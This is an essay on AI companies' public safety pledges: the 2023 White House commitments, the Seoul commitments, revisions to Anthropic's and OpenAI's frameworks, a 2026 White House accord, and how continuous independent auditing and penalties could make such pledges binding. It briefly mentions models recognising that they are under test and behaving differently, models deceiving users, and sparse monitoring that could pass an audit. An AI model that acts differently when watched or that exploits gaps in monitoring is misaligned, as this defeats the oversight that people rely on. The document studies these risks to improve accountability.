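# Public pledges and binding commitments by AI companies: enforcing stated values through continuous independent auditing

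## Pledges, audits and the proposal to join them

Writers on AI policy use the term "frontier developers" for the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set the cutoff at systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. Much of what bears on the safety of these systems happens out of public view, in training runs, internal tests and meetings about whether to release a model, so outsiders rely a good deal on the companies' promises.

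Most of these promises are public pledges, which a company makes openly and no outside party can enforce. A binding commitment has specific terms, someone entitled to enforce them, a real penalty for breach, and no way for the company to withdraw on its own. One proposal would turn these pledges into binding commitments by placing a neutral auditor in each company year-round. The auditor would have the right to read internal records and messages, and would report breaches to someone able to act on them.

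### Four kinds of public statement

In a joint pledge, several companies sign the same text. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX did this in September 2026, when they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that under the accord each company is to have an independent external auditor assess whether its internal controls work. Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the six companies later agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December 2026.

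A safety framework is longer and belongs to one company, which uses it to set out which risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar documents within months. Anthropic (2026) later explained that its original version rested on "if-then" promises to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July 2026 and is the fifth since the start of that year, counting small revisions. Anthropic describes it as voluntary.

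Companies also set out their stated values, the general aims that they say guide them, in missions and charters. Anthropic, for example, says it is dedicated to building AI that is "steerable, interpretable and safe". It would be hard to tell when a company had stopped living up to that.

Finally, an executive may announce a pledge. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an essay that the company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). On 12 September Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, which he runs.

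### What an audit consists of

In an audit, an auditor examines evidence about a company (the auditee) against set criteria and reports a conclusion. A criterion is a statement precise enough for evidence to show whether the company met it.

Anthropic's policy contains one promise that is easy to audit and another that is harder. The company promises to publish a Risk Report, which describes the dangers its models pose and what it is doing about them, every three to six months. The wording nearly supplies the criterion, that no more than six months pass between reports, and anyone can check this from the publication dates on a website. Anthropic also promises that the reports will cover some models it uses only in-house, including any it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A reader cannot tell from a report whether such a model is missing, so checking this promise requires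 access to the company. An auditor would need a list of the models running there, some way of knowing that the list is complete, and an agreed definition of "large-scale".

Brundage and colleagues distinguish two parts of an auditor's job: verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true, and evaluation, which means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or the organisation that runs it. Their "frontier AI audit" includes both and relies on non-public information. They give two main reasons for using outside auditors. First, a developer may not fully understand the risks of what it has built, and a close-knit team can dismiss its own doubts. Second, the developer is competing on capability, speed and market position while it decides whether its product is too dangerous to sell.

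External and internal audits differ more in whom the auditors report to than in who employs them. An outside body carries out an external audit for people who cannot examine the company themselves, such as investors, customers or the public. Internal audit is part of the company, though the company can hire an outside firm to do the work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a standing check on how the company governs itself and manages risk. Internal auditors report directly to the board, which gives them some independence from the managers whose work they examine, and in principle they have access to everything. Listed firms and banks have long had internal audit departments.

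Model evaluation is what most outside checking of AI has consisted of so far. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test a model to see what it can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it can carry out a cyberattack or will deceive its users. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), lists three limits of doing this on a finished model shortly before release:

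- Some of the worst harm could come earlier, while the company is using the model internally.
- Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.
- A model may recognise that it is under test and behave differently.

So even if a tester finds a model harmless in the laboratory, it takes an audit to find out whether the company followed its own rules in building it.

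The law lets government inspectors visit a company without its consent and demand its records. An auditor ordinarily reports findings and leaves others to act on them. Some industries are under supervision, in which government officials watch a company continuously and use their judgment about what to require of it.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

A company can make a pledge sincerely and still break it. This usually happens because competitors' actions make the pledge much harder to keep than it was when the company made it.

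Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, share a market worth $100 million a month. Customers will accept a model that is slightly behind, so each company takes in $50 million a month as long as neither is more than two months ahead. If the gap grows larger, customers start to leave, and the leader's monthly income rises to $80 million while the other's falls to $20 million. Alder promises to spend two months before each release on safety tests, which cost $10 million to run. Its directors care about safety and would pay $60 million for the tests, which mean fewer accidents and an easier conscience. The companies are level when Alder makes the promise, so a pause would leave it at most two months behind and lose it no customers. The directors sincerely intend to keep the promise, since they would pay only $10 million for something they value at $60 million.

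A year later Birch is two months ahead, having skipped some tests of its own. If Alder pauses now, it falls four months behind. Suppose it then needs six months to get close to Birch again. It loses $30 million a month, $180 million in all, and the tests still cost $10 million. The wording of the promise and the directors' values have not changed, but pausing would now cost $190 million for the same $60 million benefit.

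Now suppose that skipping the tests carries a $150 million fine. If Alder breaks its promise, it loses the $60 million benefit and pays the fine, a total of $210 million. Keeping the promise costs $190 million, so Alder runs the tests. If Birch values testing as Alder does and faces the same fine, it would not have skipped its own tests, because it would gain at most $180 million in extra sales and the $10 million it saves.

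All this assumes that somebody notices the breach. If Alder thinks it has an even chance of being caught, the expected fine is only $75 million, the total cost of breaking the promise falls to $135 million, and the tests do not happen. With these numbers, the penalty works only if the chance of detection is above about 87 per cent ($190 million less $60 million, divided by $150 million). A larger fine would lower that threshold, but no fine will deter a breach if the chance of detection is zero.

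It also matters who faces the penalty. If only Alder does, Alder keeps its promise and loses customers to Birch. Anthropic cites a similar worry to explain why it no longer promises certain safeguards regardless of what others do. If one developer paused while the rest carried on, the company argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that when Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development, one of its executives told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Some promises in the newer policy explicitly depend on competitors' progress, as if Alder promised to test unless Birch was close behind. If Anthropic has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises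 to delay its work until it can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

Real gaps between companies are about as narrow as the invented ones. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which he called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

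Competition may also push companies toward responsible practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for a "Race to the Top". He reports that Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks people underestimate this effect, though he grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Such pressure would raise the $60 million that Alder's directors put on testing, though not necessarily past $190 million.

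### The proposal in outline

The proposal tries to supply what Alder's promise lacked, and Alder can serve to show what each part is for.

First, the promise has to be binding, so that Alder can't rewrite it alone and a named party can enforce it. It also needs testable criteria, because "safety tests before each release" leaves open which tests count, which version of the model they must be run on, and whether letting Alder's own engineers use the model is a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds its design on this step, with the developer making definite claims about safety and outsiders trying to verify or falsify them.

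The auditor should be neutral, meaning that their appointment, pay and future work do not depend on pleasing Alder. Anthropic accepts part of this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), where it says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A subtler danger is capture, in which an overseer gradually comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Auditors who work alongside the staff for a year may come to see things as the staff do.

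That danger comes with the next part of the proposal, continuous presence. If the auditor visits only in January, Alder has eleven months to skip a test and cover it up. Even when the company is honest, Brundage and colleagues note, a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the company adjusts the model or the software around it. Continuous auditing therefore runs all year, through standing access, data feeds and unscheduled checks.

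The auditor also needs a right of access that Alder cannot refuse, narrow or end on its own, including access to internal communications such as email, chat and meeting records. This is the most intrusive demand in the proposal. The argument for it is that formal records often show only that a procedure took place. Alder's log might show two full months of testing, while a chat message shows that a manager told the team to leave out the tests the model was likely to fail.

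Finally, the auditor reports a breach to someone who can impose the $150 million fine, delay the release or impose another consequence that Alder would want to avoid.

Writers have proposed different versions of this. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, free of commercial and political influence, to examine whole companies with deep access to confidential information, and grade audits by how much assurance each one gives. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, would place staff from third-party organisations permanently inside the companies, where they would join the internal chat, read logs, ask executives for interviews and be able to contact the government directly. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organisation GovAI, would give the job to public servants, who could gather information from inside a company and use their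 discretion to offer guidance, require changes or delay a launch. Amodei has asked for legislation that provides for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, as Ortutay reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Wills and Leicht disagree most about who should hold the power to act. Wills would give the same officials the power to investigate and to intervene. Leicht would separate these powers because he thinks embedding government staff in private companies is too intrusive. His evaluators would investigate and report, and any order to a company would require a separate decision by the government.

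## How companies have kept their public pledges

AI companies had made promises at the White House before the accord of September 2026. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

### The White House commitments of 2023

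*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed the sixteen signatories by breaking the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, the commitment to red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, became three questions: whether the company uses its own staff, whether it also brings in outsiders, and whether the exercises cover every risk the commitment lists. Two of the researchers separately answered all 480 questions (30 for each company), and the whole team then settled the disagreements. A company earned a point only where the researchers could cite public evidence.

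OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83.3 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with four. The overall average was 52 per cent, but averages varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Label AI-made images and sound so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 64% |
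| Research on societal risks | Study harms such as bias and threats to privacy | 55% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Attack their own models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Put AI to work on major public problems | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 34% |
| Model weight security | Protect trained models from theft | 17% |

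Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting them, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. The top score is slightly inflated because companies that make no images or sound got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged about 84 per cent. All sixteen companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which the market rewards anyway, as Wang and colleagues remark.

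These scores measure what companies disclose. A company that protects its model weights well but says nothing publicly about it scores zero, though it has a decent reason not to disclose the details, since they would help a thief. A zero for third-party reporting is better evidence that a company did nothing, because a reward can't attract reports if nobody has heard of it.

Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse images. No published document would show whether OpenAI kept its 2023 pledge to set aside a fifth of its computing power for safety research.

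The two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480 questions, mainly because of how the commitments were worded. Although they were on the same team and read the same documents, they could not agree on, for example, whether a company had "empowered" its trust and safety staff. Only the commitment on public reporting gave the public a way to check compliance. Nobody was assigned to monitor the companies, so volunteers did it. After a year, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* wrote to the seven original signatories, and six replied. Wang and colleagues, who work at three American universities, produced the first comprehensive assessment.

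The researchers make three recommendations. Commitments should specify what a company must do and what evidence would show that it had done it. They should fit the company's place in the industry, since a promise to protect model weights means little from a firm that mostly uses other people's models. And companies should publish regular reports that match each promise to particular actions. The researchers cite an Anthropic web page as a good example of such reporting, but add that the page does not prove the company met their standard. Anthropic (2026) still maintains an overview of this kind.

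### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Several had not made such pledges before, including Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

Checking whether a document exists is much easier than checking whether a company has "empowered" a team. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies later signed, and twelve have published frameworks. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) also counted twelve in November 2025. At most twelve of the twenty signatories can therefore have met the deadline for publishing a framework, and at least eight still had not published one nine months after it passed.

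Some of these frameworks are still missing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, urges Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) to publish a full framework, more than two years after both companies signed in Seoul. The companies that did publish technically kept their promise, but the institute found that some of their documents lack numerical thresholds or don't make clear who has the authority to stop a release.

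### How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their frameworks

Companies can change the frameworks they publish. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

The provision that drew the most attention required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work could not keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, and Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes it as a commitment to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with two lists. The first sets out what the company plans to do regardless of what others do. The second, which is more demanding, sets out the steps the whole industry would need to take to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)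 says of these steps, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Part of the reason was the fear that careless competitors would set the pace. Anthropic also cited problems it had applying the old policy. It had expected to see clearly when a model crossed a danger threshold, but instead found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. To find out, it supported a long trial in a real laboratory. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

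Another difficulty with the higher safety levels was that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers would require security that the research organisation RAND describes as "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time it needed such protection, but they had moved slowly. It could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to pass, but it says this would have defeated the purpose.

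Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Under the April 2025 version, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the reason that as models become more capable, safety will increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards. This is a fair argument for the change to the "high risk" rule. A model that could help a criminal break into a bank may be safe enough to sell if the company can reliably stop criminals from using it that way. The argument does not support the condition about rivals, because a competitor's release affects only how much good OpenAI would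 do by holding back, not whether OpenAI's own model is safe.

OpenAI has since had to apply the new approach. It announced in *Path to Astra*, in September 2026, that its model Astra was the first to reach the critical level for cyberattack and would need stronger safeguards. Under the rule as *Fortune* describes it, OpenAI would have had to conclude that Astra presented no more than a medium risk before releasing it.

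The 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks, which now fall into three areas. The first version had rated persuasion as critical if a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion did not fit its definition of a severe harm and that it could deal with political manipulation through its terms of service. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that persuasion calls partly for a response from society, but he thinks OpenAI should still track it.

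### The July 2026 study

In July 2026 the American public radio network NPR carried WBUR's short item *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which covered the Future of Life Institute's index. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of the evidence was public. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine completed. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the final grades are averages. Anthropic did best with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

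The headline about weakened commitments is based on the institute's finding that four of the nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Only five of the nine had a full framework to weaken, since Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had none. The fifth was xAI, and the reviewers thought its thresholds were in effect non-binding.

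Readers have reasons to treat the grades with caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies like itself that release their models openly. The grades also measure how good a company's practices are, not whether they have got worse. Anthropic's overall grade did not change from the previous edition, even though it is on the list of companies that retreated. The count of four is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare an old framework with a new one.

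A company that weakens its written pledge does not always act less cautiously. When the institute collected its evidence, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed slowing down, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped together. Since then each has slowed down alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. This followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs of how capable Astra was at cyberattack. In November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced the six-week delay in training its next model. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve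 safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

A company may pause without having promised to, and these pauses were probably expensive. But nobody outside the companies was entitled to them. Anthropic and OpenAI each decided when to stop and will decide when to start again. In April 2026, Anthropic had added a line to its policy to make clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

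The Midas Project, a watchdog group that publicly tracks breaches of and changes to companies' safety policies, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies tend to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Because the group looks for breaches, it is less likely to hear about releases that companies quietly delayed, so its record cannot show how often companies put a release ahead of a commitment.

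### The case for pledges that can change

The main merit of voluntary frameworks is that they led some companies to act. Anthropic says it built increasingly accurate filters for both users' requests and the model's answers to meet its own rule on chemical and biological weapons, and that it switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Some other developers now use similar filters for biological weapons. Anthropic also thinks its framework and others like it helped shape the laws in California, New York and the European Union that now require developers to publish such documents.

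This is Anthropic's account of its own influence, and it is hard to know what other companies would have done anyway. The White House scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that joined two months later averaged below 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers scored higher because their practices already fitted the commitments better, rather than because signing early made them behave better. Still, somebody had to write the first framework before others could copy it, and I doubt that a legislature would have done so in 2023.

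The ability to revise a framework also matters, because some early rules were mistakes, and a company that could never change such a rule would have to break it or pretend to meet it. Anthropic's first policy, for example, called for tests with a sixfold safety margin, meant to catch a dangerous ability well before a larger model acquired it. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence.

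Critics of the 2026 rewrite object more to what Anthropic had led people to expect than to revision itself. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, an Anthropic insider points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The writer concedes that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. In a reply to the post on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalled hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

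### Learning or retreat

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It changed the interval to six months, saying that a rushed schedule made for worse tests. The change may have been a sensible correction, or Anthropic may have extended the deadline because it had missed it.

One way to tell is whether the new rule does the old rule's job. The same review found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. If Anthropic needed the extra time for quality, later tests should have used those techniques. An outsider with access to the test records could check that.

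In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to narrow its security standard for more dangerous models. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. After the change, it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders in general, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. Anthropic called the revision minor, but made it in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model. The timing looks suspicious, though people often learn what a rule requires only when they have to carry it out.

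It is harder to judge whether Anthropic kept its pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher safety levels. But two weeks before the rewrite, it reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for automating AI research. It judged that its newest model had not crossed that threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

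If companies revise their rules because they have learned something, they should sometimes make them stricter. Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its rules. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But most of the additions concern what Anthropic must report and who may examine it, while the main deletion concerns when it must pause. Because reporting costs much less than pausing, a company under commercial pressure would probably make changes of this kind.

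Anthropic argues that public goals can work even when they are not binding, and it has some evidence for this. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a system for finding ways around its weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October. The goal had a date and a measurable result, which is more than most of the White House commitments had, but Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had passed.

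The strongest evidence about why a company changed its policy would come from inside the company, since the published versions would be the same whatever the motive. Suppose Anthropic's scientists had warned in 2024 that nobody could measure the biological thresholds, and had proposed something better. The 2026 rewrite would then look like slow learning. It would look more like a response to competition if the first complaint about the thresholds had come from managers worried about a competitor's next release.

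## What makes a commitment binding

Outsiders can rarely learn why a company changed one of its rules, but they can ask whether it was free to change it. A commitment binds a company when it meets four conditions:

- The promise has definite content, so that evidence could show a breach.
- Someone other than the company is entitled to enforce it.
- A breach brings a penalty that outweighs what the company gains from it.
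- The company cannot withdraw from the promise or rewrite it on its own.

An ordinary building contract can meet all four. A builder promises to finish a roof by 1 June and to pay the customer for every day of delay. The customer can sue for the money. The builder can't move the date alone, but the two of them can agree on a later one. This flexibility matters for AI because some early safety rules turned out to be mistakes. A binding commitment can change, as long as someone other than the company has to consent.

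If a commitment fails one condition, meeting the others does little to make it binding. If the builder had promised to finish "in good time", a court might not be able to tell whether he was late. If he could change the deadline on 31 May, the customer would never have grounds to sue.

### When a penalty deters

Economists who study law enforcement consider a penalty large enough to deter a breach if p × S > G, where p is the chance that someone catches the company and penalises it, S is the size of the penalty, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

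Alder, the invented company that fell behind its competitor, would save $190 million by skipping its safety tests but lose a benefit that its directors value at $60 million, so its G is $130 million. Its p depends on both discovery and punishment, because an authority that learns of a breach may lack the proof or the will to act. If, without an auditor, outsiders would discover 40 per cent of such breaches and the authority would penalise three-quarters of those, p is 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.30. An auditor who works inside the company all year might raise the chance of discovery to 95 per cent, which would bring p to about 0.71.

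| Fine (S) | Expected penalty without an auditor | Expected penalty with an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| $150 million | $45 million | $107 million |
| $200 million | $60 million | $143 million |
| $450 million | $135 million | $321 million |

Alder runs the tests only if the expected penalty is above $130 million. That takes a fine of more than $433 million without an auditor, but only about $183 million with one. The auditor raises p but doesn't change S, which is set by a legislature, a court or a contract. If the fine were $150 million, even an auditor who caught every breach would bring the expected penalty to only $112.5 million, and Alder would still skip the tests. If there were no fine, the expected penalty would be zero with or without an auditor, leaving reputation aside for now.

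G also changes over time. On the day Alder made its promise, it would have lost by breaking it, so any penalty would have looked large enough. A fine has to be large enough to deter a breach when the company is furthest behind.

The calculation treats Alder as one person, but when a company's managers risk a fine, its shareholders pay it. A manager whose bonus depends on an early release may skip the tests even if the company would lose overall. A penalty on the manager can be much smaller than a fine on the company and still deter this.

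### Sincerity, sacrifice and reputation

A sincere promise lowers G, the gain from breaking it. Alder's directors would gain $130 million by skipping the tests, but they would gain $190 million if they cared nothing for safety. Sincerity alone is enough if keeping the promise costs less than the directors think it is worth.

A company makes a costly gesture when it gives something up to show that it means what it says. Suppose Alder cancels a launch for safety reasons and loses $30 million. Outsiders learn that its directors were willing to pay that much, but the money is gone whatever Alder does next, so the loss doesn't make a later breach more expensive. Alder could instead deposit $200 million with a trustee, who would have to give it to charity if Alder skipped the safety tests it had promised. The deposit would cost Alder little while it kept its word, and losing it would work like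 a fine for breaking it.

A company that breaks a promise backed by its reputation may lose customers, recruits and investors. But nobody has set the size of that penalty or has a duty to impose it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The document is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which the White House listed in December as SpaceX.

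Each company agreed to set up four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. These controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from breaking into other people's systems. Second, an internal team makes sure that the controls work and any faults get fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

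This improves on the White House commitments of 2023, which left the checking to volunteers. But the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If Alder designed a monitor to look at one in every hundred of its model's actions, and the monitor did so, an auditor would have to report that it was operating as intended.

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on five. Stan lists them, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes some of the White House's wording.

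| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether existing staff with a new title would count |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor will examine, and for how long |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls have to work |
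| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the meeting has to happen |

Anyone can check whether a company has announced a roadmap, and a company that had hired no auditor by January would struggle to hide that. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, receive no report in all of 2027, and still have met every deadline.

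The accord does worse on the other three conditions. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report on the deadlines that describes the accord as "nonbinding". The pledges are voluntary, so a signatory can leave at any time.

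According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), *Newsweek* objected that morality is a poor way to regulate such a dangerous technology, and that few people associate the word with corporate boardrooms. That is too cynical about the executives, some of whom may feel bound by what they signed. In the deterrence condition, a moral obligation lowers G, as sincerity does. But its strength depends on the conscience of whoever runs the company at the time, and an outsider can't measure it.

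A defender of the accord could reply that a president has many informal ways to punish a company for breaking a promise. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force warned the companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Trump has also talked of setting up a ten-person board to police AI safety.

Such warnings may well influence a company. But it is hard for a company to weigh an unwritten penalty against what it would gain by breaking a pledge, and a president can punish a company that kept its word or spare one that did not. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not prove favouritism, but it gives others a reason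 to doubt that Trump would punish OpenAI.

The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished.

### Amodei's announcement of November 2026

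On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced two steps that Anthropic was taking alone. It had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January so that it could better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its makers intend. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic called the wait experimental and would postpone pretraining further if necessary.

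The delay is a gesture that sets Anthropic back, but it doesn't oblige the company to delay again next year. Amodei was mostly reporting a decision that Anthropic had already made. It is also hard to confirm from outside that the delay set the company back at all. Under StanislavKrym's post about the announcement, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage of work on them, in which case the pause would have happened anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on such a pretence. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be strange to do for show.

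Even if the delay is real and Anthropic gives up a lot for it, it could do little for safety, because Anthropic's research continues during it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial". Both may be right, because Amodei was measuring what Anthropic gives up against its competitors, while Lifland was measuring how much time the world gains.

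Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait. He estimates that if it stayed in force throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. That benefit depends on the wait lasting, and Anthropic can end its experiment whenever it chooses.

The 14-day wait is more definite than most pledges because anyone with the right records can check whether 14 days passed. The pledge's other terms require judgment. For now, Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and whether an engineer who asks a new model to fix a fault in the training software is using it to improve later models.

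Amodei hopes to "formalize" these steps over time, and the legislation he proposes would go much further. Companies would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days, a qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially, and the government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The commitments would then have an enforcer, and companies could no longer withdraw from them unilaterally. Lifland supports the idea and estimates that applying a wait of this length to every small model improvement from January 2027 would delay the automation of AI research by about two months. He would prefer a longer wait.

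### A charter that the board can amend

A company can also write a promise into its charter. Suppose Alder adopts a charter that requires two months of specified tests before every release. The board must dismiss any chief executive who skips them, but a majority of the board can amend the charter.

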